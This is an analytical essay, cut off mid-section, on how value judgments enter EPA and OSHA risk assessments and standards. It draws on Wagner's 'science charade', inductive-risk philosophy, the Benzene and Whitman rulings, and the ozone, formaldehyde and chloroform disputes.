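A second experiment at dose 50 would hardly help researchers choose between the three models. In a group of 50 animals, the models predict an average of 2.5, 1.25 and 2.2 cases, and a count of two would fit any of them. Their predictions are close at doses researchers can test, but their safe doses differ by a factor of ten thousand.

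Real disputes have produced wider gaps. Risk estimates for the same exposure to the sweetener saccharin ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the model. If all 250 million people in a country consumed that amount, the low estimate would mean a one-in-four chance of a single death, and the high estimate would mean 300,000 cancer cases.

The National Research Council, which studies scientific questions for the government, observed that models that fit the data equally well may not be equally plausible biologically. In a 1994 report that Wagner quotes, the council gave three reasons for using a linear model for most carcinogens: the model had substantial support in data and theory, it gave higher risk estimates than most plausible alternatives, and regulators should lean toward caution when they don't know which model is right. The first two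 are technical claims, which a toxicologist could dispute with evidence. The council labeled the third a policy judgment.

Philosophers have studied the same choice in radiation research. *Biological effects of low level radiation* (Longino, 1989) analyzes how evidence and outside values interact in the debate between linear and quadratic models.

### From rats to people, and from people to water

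Wagner's fourth question is how much more or less sensitive people are than the test animals. Researchers can't ethically feed people a suspected carcinogen to find out. According to Wagner, regulators have in many cases cautiously assumed that people are a hundred times more sensitive. In the example above, that assumption lowers the linear dose from 0.001 to 0.00001 and the quadratic dose from 0.32 to 0.0032. An agency that chooses the linear model and the hundredfold factor therefore sets a limit about 32,000 times stricter than one that chooses the quadratic model and no factor, even though both use the same rat data.

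Even deciding what counts as "the same dose" in a mouse and a person involves a choice. California's health department once used data on one type of cancer in male mice to estimate the human risk from benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. When it matched doses by body weight per day, the risk was 14 in a million for each part per billion of benzene. Matching by body surface area gave 170 in a million. Matching by body weight over a whole lifetime gave 580 in a million, mainly because people live much longer than mice. The department noted that nobody had done a study to determine which scale was right, and used surface area, which gave the middle estimate.

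The fifth question, how much water people drink, is again a scientific one, because surveys can measure it. If the acceptable dose is 0.002 milligrams a day and an adult drinks two liters, the water may contain up to 0.001 milligrams per liter. But Wagner's example uses the average adult, and someone who drinks four liters would get twice the acceptable dose. Whether to protect the average person or the people who drink the most is a value question, so this step is a little less scientific than Wagner's account suggests.

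The last question is how much of the formaldehyde the body absorbs. Scientists can propose plausible models of absorption, but Wagner thinks policy again determines which one an agency uses.

So the technical and value components alternate, and a full assessment contains dozens of such steps. A person needs scientific training to notice many of the choices, because a trans-scientific question looks just like a scientific one. Wagner's main complaint is that agencies present the whole assessment as science, which they have political and legal reasons to do.

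### Can an agency assess risk without managing it?

In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* recommended dividing the work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessors would use the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Managers would weigh the possible responses, considering engineering, economics and politics, and choose one. For formaldehyde, the assessors would say which concentration gives a one-in-a-million risk, and the managers would decide whether that risk was the right target.

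Separating the science from the policy choice lets people who disagree about the target use the same estimates. It also means a politician who finds a rule too expensive has to say so openly instead of asking the scientists for a lower number. The EPA adopted this separation in its 1986 guidelines, telling assessors to use "the most scientifically appropriate interpretation" and to ignore what regulators might do with the result.

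Latin, a law professor, objected that values would then determine the estimate without anyone defending them. Federal agencies under President Carter had chosen the model that predicted the highest low-dose risks among those with significant scientific support, and said they did so for safety. In 1986 the EPA preferred a slightly less protective model because it seemed a little more plausible, though the agency admitted that no model was demonstrably correct. Latin asked why a small gain in plausibility should count for more than a small gain in protection. On another disputed point, the chairman of the guideline committee defended the EPA's position as "middle-of-the-road". Latin granted that the position was scientifically tenable, but objected that good science did not require it and that the EPA had never explained why a middle position was desirable on a question of safety.

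Latin also thought that the standards of good research are poorly suited to regulation. A researcher can suspend judgment when the evidence is weak, but a regulator who does so has in effect decided that people will go on drinking the water. Latin therefore wanted social policy to play as large a part in choosing the estimate as in deciding which risks to accept.

The criticism of the 1986 guidelines is convincing, but the remedy is also risky. During the 1980s Albert Gore, then a congressman, accused the Reagan administration of interfering in the agencies to "control the science" and with it the conclusions. If officials may choose estimates based on their social consequences, an administration that wants fewer rules can use the same freedom. Latin answered that officials should make these choices openly, consistently and after public debate.

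The 1983 report was also less simplistic than the slogan people took from it. It listed the points in an assessment where evidence runs out, and called the choices made there "risk assessment policy". The council accepted that assessment involves policy, but wanted to keep that policy separate from the politics of a particular decision, for instance by having agencies settle their assumptions in advance.

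### The Benzene case

The Supreme Court had faced these problems in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million. Several studies had found leukemia among workers whose exposures were high or unknown. OSHA concluded that no level was known to be safe and in 1978 lowered the limit to one part per million, the lowest it considered feasible. It did not estimate how many lives this would save, because it distrusted both the exposure records and the models for low doses.

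The statute told OSHA to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material harm to health, which on its own seems to support what the agency did. Another section defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Four justices, in an opinion by John Paul Stevens, reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people regard driving and breathing city air as safe enough. They concluded that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a "significant" risk at existing levels. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule on a different ground, that Congress had unlawfully left the basic choice between lives and money to the agency.

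Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between them, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

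Whether the statute required a significant risk was a legal question that a court was entitled to answer. The Court's examples also partly answered the value question, and OSHA later adopted one in a thousand as its working guide. Neither the ruling nor the examples gave the agency a way to find the missing facts. Published risk estimates for saccharin ranged from one in a billion to slightly more than one in a thousand, so the choice of model could have matched the same sweetener to either of Stevens's examples.

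Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, found no basis in the statute for the new requirement and feared that workers would bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Latin similarly criticized courts for demanding numbers without asking whether agencies could produce reliable ones. The EPA's 1979 numbers for benzene show how unreliable such numbers can be. One of their three main sources was a study of Turkish shoe and handbag workers that counted 34 cases of leukemia. The researchers took the total number of workers from rudimentary official records and based their assumptions about exposure on a few sample measurements. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of one part per million, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent.

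Courts still examine such estimates closely. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the agency's finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the court found the EPA's method of assessing the risk arbitrary, unsupported by substantial evidence and short of the "best available science" that the Toxic Substances Control Act requires. In the Benzene case, by contrast, the justices had faulted OSHA for skipping a finding.

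### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers have argued more generally that values enter science wherever someone has to draw a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a deadly contaminant than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk. Rudner's argument challenges the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a hypothesis is true.

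A little algebra shows how the cost of errors sets the required level of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the town's water is dangerous. If the town acts and the water is harmless, it has raised a false alarm at a cost of *C1*. If it does nothing and the water is dangerous, the miss costs *C2*. Both costs measure how much worse off the town is than if it had chosen correctly. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C1*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *C2*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which gives the rule:

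act if *p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

Suppose a filter costs $10 million and would prevent illness that the town values at $100 million. A false alarm wastes $10 million, and a miss leaves the town $90 million worse off than if it had bought the filter. Under the rule, the town should act if the probability of danger is above 10 percent, so it should buy the filter if its experts put the probability at 20 percent. If the town valued the illness at only $20 million, the two errors would cost the same and the threshold would be 50 percent. The experts' estimate of 20 percent, based on the same evidence, would then not be enough to justify buying the filter.

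Richard Jeffrey would have seen no threat to the value-free ideal in this example. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. The rule seems to allow this, since the experts supply *p* and the town supplies the two costs. Jeffrey added that a single hypothesis may guide many decisions with different stakes. A scientist who declared the water "safe" with one town's costs in mind might mislead a hospital that used the same supply for newborn babies.

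Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 percent must accept that the evidence supports that figure, and this could also be wrong. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a further hypothesis about it. The dispute is still not fully settled, but the more practical difficulty arises earlier, while scientists are still producing the evidence.

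Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers on different occasions and counted different numbers of tumors. A pathologist has to classify even the borderline slides. Counting every doubtful case as a tumor will make some harmless chemicals look dangerous, while counting none will make some dangerous ones look harmless. These judgments are in the data before a statistician calculates a probability. Douglas concluded that scientists must consider the consequences of error when they classify evidence and choose models, as well as when they state a conclusion.

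Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal against such arguments in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists who can't settle a question can hedge by reporting a range, saying only that an outcome is possible, or making a conditional statement such as "if the linear model is right, the one-in-a-million dose is 0.001". With enough hedging, the claim becomes so secure that nobody has reason to worry that it is false, and the scientist no longer has to weigh the consequences of error.

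One objection is that hedged claims may be useless, since a town can't choose a filter if it is told that the safe dose lies somewhere between 0.001 and 10. Betz can reasonably reply that if this is all anyone knows, the town ought to hear it, because the choice is then the town's. A second objection is harder to answer. Katie Steele pointed out in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that advisers often have to express their beliefs in coarse categories such as "likely" and "very likely". An adviser whose belief falls between two categories has to round it up or down, and each direction risks a different mistake.

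The number of choices also limits how far an assessment can hedge. Just twelve two-way choices give 4,096 possible results, too many for anyone to read in a report. Betz's advice seems right for the biggest choices, such as whether to use a linear or a threshold model, since an agency can easily show both results. It isn't practical for hundreds of borderline slides. Someone has to set a rule for those beforehand, which people outside the laboratory can at least see and argue about.

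### Defaults, and a new dispute over formaldehyde

The EPA's current cancer guidelines, from 2005, rely heavily on such rules, known as defaults. Assessors first ask how a chemical causes cancer. If the evidence shows that the mechanism has a threshold, they may use a threshold model. If the evidence points to a linear effect, or if nobody has established the mechanism, they extrapolate in a straight line. A company that wants a more lenient model therefore has to supply the evidence for it. The default is a decision about inductive risk that the agency made once, in general terms, before anyone knew which company would benefit.

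The EPA also has a general range for the target risk. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, measured ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, in the air of two Texas towns. The five-day averages at three sites were 50, 75 and 172 parts per trillion. The group says the EPA considers lifetime cancer risks of up to one in 10,000 acceptably low, which for this gas corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. With a linear model, a target of one in a million would lower the limit a hundredfold, to 0.11 parts per trillion, without any change in the science. Latin described a similar shift in the 1980s, when regulators under Carter usually treated risks above one in a million as unacceptable if they could feasibly be reduced, and those under Reagan tolerated one in 10,000 or more.

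Formaldehyde has become a test of the defaults, though the dispute is about inhaling it. In January 2025 the EPA published a final evaluation that used a numerical estimate of cancer risk per unit of exposure. In December, in its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), it proposed replacing that estimate with a threshold. The EPA started from the concentration that irritates people's eyes and airways, reasoning that preventing irritation will also prevent cancer. It would also reduce the usual tenfold allowance for differences between people, because irritation happens where the gas touches the body and depends little on how someone's metabolism handles it.

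California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) objected that the revision was "not based on new science". It opposed giving up the linear estimate and the allowance for human variability, and criticized basing a limit on irritation, which it called a subjective effect. It was also concerned about moving away from the cancer guidelines without a rigorous process of public comment and independent review. A comment from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF PRHE) objected that the new approach assumes no cancer risk below a certain level.

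The EPA's new draft is more than a political reversal, despite its timing. In August 2024, before the change of administration, one of the agency's scientific advisory committees criticized the cancer estimate and reported that most of the information it heard supported a threshold. The agency now says it kept the estimate then because its leadership wanted to. But a committee's view that a threshold is more likely doesn't settle how likely it has to be before the agency stops counting cancers below it. Under the rule from the town's filter, that depends on how bad a needless restriction would be and how bad a missed carcinogen would be, and the advisers' knowledge of formaldehyde doesn't give them special authority to decide either.

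The draft was still under consideration after the comment period closed on February 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities*. The EPA has not withdrawn its conclusion that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk.

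## The ozone standard and the science charade

Since 1971, the EPA has set five limits on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, under section 109 of the Clean Air Act. It has usually presented them as what the latest studies required. Wagner calls this a "science charade," in which an agency exaggerates the role of science in a standard to avoid accountability for its policy choices. Her best-documented example is the 1979 ozone limit.

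### How 80 became 120

The 1971 limit was 80 parts per billion, averaged over an hour. When Administrator Douglas Costle reviewed it in the late 1970s, the EPA's scientists could not agree on a number, and the studies could have justified anything from 80 to 250. The evidence of harm looked fairly clear above about 150. White House economists argued that costs rose and benefits dropped sharply at around 160. David Hawkins, an assistant administrator who had come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, saw no case for relaxing the limit. Costle proposed 100 in 1978 and settled on 120 about seven months later. Several large cities had readings between 120 and 150, and a limit of 120 let the EPA keep pressing those cities' states for cleaner air.

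Costle said in a 1981 interview that people could have argued against any number he picked, and called the choice "a value judgment". The official notice, however, contained fifteen pages of scientific justification and attributed the number to the Administrator's "informed scientific judgment". It had four sentences on economic effects, although Costle had reportedly postponed a press conference to look at more economic data. Industry and the environmental group both sued. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the limit because the EPA had considered the relevant studies and reasoned from them rationally.

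The notice was partly true. The EPA explained that studies suggested possible harm below 150, which is a scientific reason for a limit somewhat lower than that. But it never explained why the margin should be 30 parts per billion instead of 50 or 70. The EPA had been franker in its 1978 proposal, where it conceded that any choice between zero and 150 was "necessarily subjective".

### Honest mistakes and planned ones

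Wagner doesn't think every agency that does this means to deceive. In an unintentional charade, officials hand a standard to their scientists because the statute sounds scientific. Cautious scientists may then keep looking for answers that research can't provide, and the agency sets no standard. Others fill the gaps with their own values and mistake the result for professional judgment. Before the EPA could limit lead in the air in 1978, for example, it had to decide how much lead in the blood was safe. Levels from 30 to 38 micrograms per deciliter were equally plausible. The agency chose 30 and cited "prudent health policy". R. Shep Melnick, a political scientist who studied the decision, concluded that 30 must have appealed partly because it was a round number, 25 percent below the threshold scientists had previously recognized.

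The ozone limit was an intentional charade, in which senior officials know that science cannot determine the number, choose it by compromise, and publish only the science. In a premeditated charade, officials make the decision first and then look for studies to support it. Wagner's main example is formaldehyde. In a February 1982 memo, John Todhunter, an EPA assistant administrator, recommended against regulating it because the data did not show a significant risk to people. But the agency had dropped formaldehyde as a priority seven months earlier, around the time its officials were holding closed meetings with the industry. The head of the EPA's own advisory committee on cancer risk testified that the memo's science was "clearly tailored to fit the decision". In 1984, under a new Administrator, the EPA reversed itself, although studies published in between had, if anything, weakened the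 case for regulation.

The evidence of premeditation is circumstantial but fairly strong, because Todhunter admitted that the agency already had no plans to regulate formaldehyde when he arrived. Someone who read only the published explanations for lead, ozone and formaldehyde could not have told which officials had fooled themselves and which meant to fool others. Wagner therefore seeks to change what agencies must publish and what they gain by hiding a choice.

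### What officials gain

An Administrator who admits to trading some illness against some jobs will offend people who want less regulation and people who want no risk. These are often the same people, since polls found that the public wanted both. Presenting the number as a finding avoids the argument. It also helps inside the government. Costle expected that numbers from scientists would "lend more credibility to the decision" when he defended it before Congress. Superiors may reject an estimate if the analyst stresses how uncertain it is, while an analyst who gives a precise figure has an easier time with White House reviewers. Scientists benefit too, because research funds and influence go to problems that seem to need science, and voters can't remove a scientist who has made policy without saying so.

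The legal incentives trouble Wagner more, because they come from rules meant to keep agencies accountable. An agency must invite public comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones. One EPA proposal on new chemicals drew comments that raised 400 issues. By using technical language, an agency can reduce the number of people who are able to comment.

Lobby groups have the staff to expose a hidden policy choice, but they seldom do so. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council campaigned against Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree. The council estimated that Alar would cause 240 cancers per million among children who ate average amounts of treated food. The EPA's estimate was lower, mainly because it made different assumptions about how potent Alar was and how many apples children ate. Neither the council nor the industry told the public that the dispute was about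 these assumptions. Each accused the other of getting the science wrong, which is more damaging than accusing it of having different priorities.

Courts give agencies the strongest incentive to describe policy choices as science, because a rule described that way is more likely to survive review. Judges demand detailed technical support for a rule, then defer to the agency once they see it, especially on what they call the frontiers of science. They are more likely to second-guess a policy choice that an agency states openly, and Wagner finds their reversals close to random.

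### Costs the EPA may not mention

The law gives the EPA one more reason to credit science for its ozone standard. In 1980 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it sets limits under section 109. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a challenge to the ozone and fine particle limits that the EPA adopted under Carol Browner in 1997.

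Browner had replaced the one-hour ozone limit of 120 with a limit of 80 averaged over eight hours, because newer studies had found effects from longer exposures to lower concentrations. The EPA had compared eight-hour limits of 70, 80 and 90. Its scientific advisory committee reported that there was no "bright line" between them in how much protection they gave, and that choosing among them was a policy judgment. The members who named a limit chose 80 or more.

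The EPA gave three main reasons for not lowering the ozone limit to 70 parts per billion. The best-established effects at such levels were temporary, and the serious ones were uncertain. No member of the committee had supported a limit below 80. And 70 was closer to the peaks that natural sources sometimes produce in a few places. In 1999 the appeals court found no principle in these reasons. It took the first to mean only that less ozone means less risk, which is true at every level. It added that the committee's eminence could not settle whether the EPA was using its power lawfully, because that is not a scientific question. The court held that the EPA had read the statute so loosely that it became an unconstitutional grant of legislative power.

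The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that limits "requisite" to protect health must be neither higher nor lower than necessary, and that Congress does not have to specify how much harm is too much.

Nobody has found a level of ozone below which everyone is safe, so only a limit of zero would remove all risk. But zero would end most industry and traffic, and no Administrator has proposed it. The obvious reason for stopping at 80 is that going lower would cost too much for what it would achieve. Because the agency is banned from weighing costs, an Administrator who gave that reason would lose in court. Whatever the real reason was, the Administrator could say instead that the evidence of harm became too weak below 80, and would probably win.

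However, the ruling did not force the EPA to claim that it had derived the number from science. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer explained how an Administrator could stop above zero without mentioning money. People call football equipment safe even though it leaves a risk they would never accept in drinking water. An Administrator may openly consider how severe the effects are, how many people suffer them, how certain the estimates are, and what risks the public ordinarily tolerates. The Administrator may lawfully accept the remaining risk, but not on the grounds that removing it is expensive. In practice, public tolerance is hard to separate from expense, because the risks people tolerate depend partly on what it would cost to avoid them.

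In *Shifting Sands* (2004), law professors Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argued that the EPA had used science to avoid giving policy reasons for its 1997 decisions, and had never stated a consistent principle for stopping where it did. If mild and uncertain effects were a reason to prefer an ozone standard of 80 to one of 70, they were also some reason to prefer 90 to 80, because the effects become milder and less certain with each step down. And if the harm remaining at 90 was a reason to set a lower standard, the harm remaining at 80 was also some reason to go below 80. To justify taking one step but not the next, an agency needs a view about how much harm is acceptable, which studies of ozone's effects on the lungs can't provide.

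A defender of the EPA can reply that many sensible judgments lack a formula. A parent who lets a child bicycle to school but not along the highway may be unable to say exactly how much traffic makes the difference. The Supreme Court took roughly this view of the statute, and in 2002 the appeals court upheld the 80 limit as reasonable. But the parent doesn't claim that the route was determined by traffic research. Coglianese and Marchant's complaint still holds, because a decision can be reasonable enough for a court to uphold even when its official explanation leaves out what decided it.

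Wagner, writing before *Whitman*, thought that bans on weighing costs could explain only a small part of the charade. She counted two statutory provisions that courts had read as imposing such a ban, and agencies disguised policy as science under many others.

### What the public and the science lose

People can't argue about the value choice in a standard if they can't find it, so groups that want to take part need their own experts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had two scientists with doctorates in 1970 and about twelve in 1980, which few neighborhood groups could match. Spending on experts also affects who is listened to. In one survey, 48 percent of the staff at Minnesota's environmental agency thought industry data were reasonably accurate, while 3 percent thought the same of citizens' data. Members of Congress and even agency heads may also miss the value choices in a risk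 estimate.

According to Wagner, the science suffers as well. If an agency hides which points were uncertain, other scientists can't check how it dealt with them. Sponsors see less reason to fund research on questions the agency seems to have answered. And when two agencies announce conflicting "findings" about the same chemical, the public may conclude that scientists can't be trusted, although the agencies may have differed only in how cautious they wanted to be.

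Wagner's main remedy is to amend section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency would list each point the science could not settle, the assumption it made there, and its reason. Courts would strike down a rule if the agency had not clearly identified and explained the facts and policy judgments behind it. If the agency had done so, courts would have to give those facts and judgments "great deference". The deference is essential because agencies that disclosed their policy choices would otherwise just be showing opponents where to attack. Under the amendment, lobby groups would finally have a reason to expose the charade, since they could defeat a rule by showing that the agency had hidden a choice, without proving that the choice was bad.

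Wagner also describes a milder version that a President could impose by executive order. The agency would publish two possible standards, one based on cautious assumptions throughout and the other on risk-tolerant ones, with the economic consequences of each. For ozone in 1979, it might have published both 80 and 250. Readers would see how wide a range of standards the science allowed, though not which assumptions had mattered most.

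Neither version would solve the problem in the ozone case. If costs influenced Costle, a complete list of his reasons would have included one that the statute forbids, and courts don't defer to an unlawful reason. Only Congress could make it legally safe for the EPA to disclose all its reasons, by letting it consider costs.

### The advisers learn to say which is which

Congress never adopted the amendment, but later disputes over ozone have produced something similar. The table gives the eight-hour limits in parts per billion.

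| Year | What the EPA did | What its advisers had told it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Set 80 | No clear line between 70, 80 and 90 |
| 2008 | Set 75 | Choose between 60 and 70 |
| 2015 | Set 70 | The science supports 60 to 70; as policy, go below 70 |
| 2020 | Kept 70 | Most members found 70 adequate |
| 2023 | Began a new review | Most members favored 55 to 60 |

In 2008 EPA Administrator Stephen Johnson set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, above the range that the committee had unanimously recommended. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain such a departure. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the appeals court reasoned that the kind of explanation required depended on the kind of advice. If the committee had concluded that ozone harms people at 70 parts per billion, the EPA needed a scientific answer. If the committee had only thought that people deserved a wider margin of safety,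 the Administrator could make a different policy judgment. The court couldn't tell which the committee had meant, and it upheld the limit.

The committee's next advice, in 2014, separated the science from the policy. It found enough scientific evidence for any limit from 60 to 70 and acknowledged that choosing within that range was a policy decision. It then recommended a limit below 70, because 70 might leave too little margin of safety, and called this recommendation policy advice. The EPA chose 70 in 2015, and the appeals court upheld that choice in 2019 because the Administrator was free to reject the policy advice. This is close to what Wagner wanted, although the scientists separated the science from the policy themselves and the court enforced the separation only indirectly.

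Not every motive came into the open. In January 2010 the EPA proposed lowering the ozone limit from 75 parts per billion to between 60 and 70. In September 2011 President Barack Obama asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, and mentioned the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The statute bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets the limit, but a President can still cite them as a reason to delay setting a new one.

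### The charade in reverse

Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, accepts that agencies often present policy as science, but complains that they also exaggerate the limits of science to keep a cautious policy. His examples deserve an answer, even though he was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members gain when agencies relax cautious assumptions.

The strongest example concerns chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. The EPA must set a goal for the level in drinking water at which it expects no harm to health, with a margin of safety. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero, on its usual assumption that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Reviews by outside experts then indicated that chloroform causes cancer only after doses high enough to kill cells, which the body replaces by rapid growth. This suggested a safe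 threshold, and in 1998 the EPA asked for comments on a goal of 0.3 milligrams per liter. Later that year it adopted zero anyway. It agreed that the science behind a threshold was "well-founded", but wanted more consultation before departing from "a long-held EPA policy". In 2000 the appeals court struck down the goal because Congress had told the EPA to use the best available science.

Conrad's second example is the insecticide chlorpyrifos, which blocks enzymes called cholinesterases. The EPA could measure this effect in blood plasma, red blood cells or nervous tissue. It had animal data for all three, but only the effect in nervous tissue had been linked to impairment. The EPA relied on the plasma data, presumably because the change shows up there at the lowest doses. The World Health Organization declined to use the plasma data because it had found no evidence that the plasma effect does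 any harm.

The chlorpyrifos case seems weaker than the chloroform case. An agency can sensibly base a limit on an early warning sign, even a harmless one, provided it says it is being cautious. With chloroform, the EPA had acknowledged the evidence for a threshold and set it aside out of habit. If that evidence is good, a value judgment about caution cannot change the fact that there is a threshold.

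Conrad argues more generally that the border between science and policy moves. Wagner wrote that science could not choose between a model with a threshold and one without. By 2003 researchers could use computer models to follow a chemical through the body's tissues and test the predictions against measurements. They could also see which genes a low dose switches on. A list of policy choices drawn up in 1995 would therefore contain some that have since become technical questions. This is a reason to revise the list regularly, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

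Conrad also asks how anyone who thinks science is so limited can know that society needs more restrictions on toxic chemicals. This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss risk assessment altogether, but Wagner's position is more moderate. She holds that science determines which assumptions are plausible, even where it can't establish which of them to use.

### Can anyone split the parts?

Other critics doubt the separation itself. Yellin, in *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government*, argued in 1983 that environmental controversies "cannot be split into technical and legal parts". Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise agencies and found that their work mixes evidence with social and political judgment. She thought a rigid separation unwise. The borderline tumor slides in the dioxin studies give this view some support.

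The ozone committee's 2014 advice suggests that a rougher separation of science from values is possible. Its members had to say which of their conclusions a new Administrator could reject without contradicting the evidence, and they could do so without removing every value judgment from every lung study. Experts can often do this for the big choices, such as the margin of safety, even if nobody can do it for hundreds of small ones.

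A more practical worry is that courts may overturn rules when agencies are candid about the basis for them. The workplace agency OSHA lost the Benzene case after admitting that it could not put a number on the cancer risk. In 1983 another court struck down a federal rule on formaldehyde foam insulation because it relied on a single experiment with rats. Over the next eight years, the commission that issued the rule did not try to regulate another toxic product. Wagner relies on Congress to order courts to defer to agencies, but a judge who dislikes a policy can still find the agency's explanation unclear. *Loper Bright* has probably increased the risk, because an agency that labels a choice as policy is now more exposed to the argument that Congress never gave it that choice.

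### From "bad science" to "gold standard science"

Critics of the 1997 limit on fine particles demanded the raw data behind a Harvard study the EPA had relied on. Congress responded in 1998 with the Shelby Amendment, which opened data from federally funded research to the public. The Data Quality Act, passed two years later, lets people petition agencies to correct information. Congress added both to spending bills, with little or no debate.

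Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, argued that such reforms were aimed at the wrong problem. Their supporters had no meaningful evidence that agencies regularly used unsound studies. She thought the real complaint was that nobody had said how much evidence it takes to overturn a cautious assumption. An industry that calls the science bad may just want the agency to give up the assumption sooner. Wagner and Conrad are closer on this point than their titles suggest. The chloroform dispute was about how much evidence was enough, and a rule stating that in advance might have settled it.

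In May 2025 President Donald Trump revived the cause with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine qualities that federal science must have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. A senior appointee in each agency oversees complaints and can have scientific information corrected and employees disciplined.

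The White House science office issued guidance in June, and agencies then drew up plans. The plan from the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, included support for replication studies. Officials have also used the phrase "gold-standard science" more loosely. When Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the government's vaccine advisers in June 2025, he described the new members as committed to it, vouching for them before they had reviewed any evidence.

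Supporters such as Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, present the order as a return to ordinary scientific norms at a time when many published results fail to replicate and public trust has fallen. Few scientists object to the norms. Opponents of the order include Brian Nosek, a psychologist and leading advocate of replication. He and several other scientists argued in *The Guardian* that it would let political appointees decide which science counts, and thousands of researchers signed a similar open letter. They fear that an appointee could discard an unwelcome study for missing a standard that hardly any study meets in full. Epidemiologists, for example, can't publish patients' medical records, and nobody can repeat a disaster to check the results.

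Parts of the order would help to separate science from policy. Wagner wanted agencies to disclose uncertainty, and an agency that documents how uncertainty carries through a model helps readers spot the policy choices. But the order doesn't require agencies to list their policy judgments, and it gives courts no power to check for such a list. It also treats excessive caution as a defect in the science. How cautious to be when the evidence is incomplete is a value question, so an appointee who rejects an assumption as "overly precautionary" is making a policy choice and presenting it as a judgment about scientific quality. In Wagner's milder remedy, the agency would publish a deliberately cautious estimate next to a risk-tolerant one. The order makes the cautious estimate harder to use and contains no similar provision about the risk-tolerant one.

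One of the order's own examples, which it cites as a failure of science, illustrates the confusion. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the agency in the herring case, had used worst-case assumptions to estimate how many endangered right whales would die in lobster gear. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington rejected this approach. It found no fault with the biologists' data but objected to the agency's belief that the Endangered Species Act required it to give whales the benefit of the doubt. How much caution the statute required was a legal question, which the court answered by reading the statute.

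## The greenhouse gas finding: defended as science, repealed as law

An agency can also shift a whole decision from a technical question to a legal one. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it defended the finding as science. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding without deciding whether the science was right, because it had concluded that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change.

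Both decisions rest on section 202(a) of the Act. It requires the Administrator to limit new vehicles' emissions of any air pollutant that, in the Administrator's "judgment", causes or contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Climate scientists can estimate how much greenhouse gases warm the planet and what effects the warming has. Whether "air pollution" includes gases that harm people by changing the climate is a legal question. The word "endanger" also raises a value question about how likely and how serious a harm must be before the government acts, and Congress gave that decision to the Administrator.

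### A judgment the EPA could not decline to make

Nineteen environmental organizations asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate four greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, under President George W. Bush. It argued that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, so it had no power to regulate them. It said that even if it had the power, it would not use it, because regulating vehicles alone would be piecemeal, would interfere with another agency's fuel economy standards, and would undercut the President's plan to rely on voluntary measures, research and international talks. The Department of Justice defended both positions before the Supreme Court.

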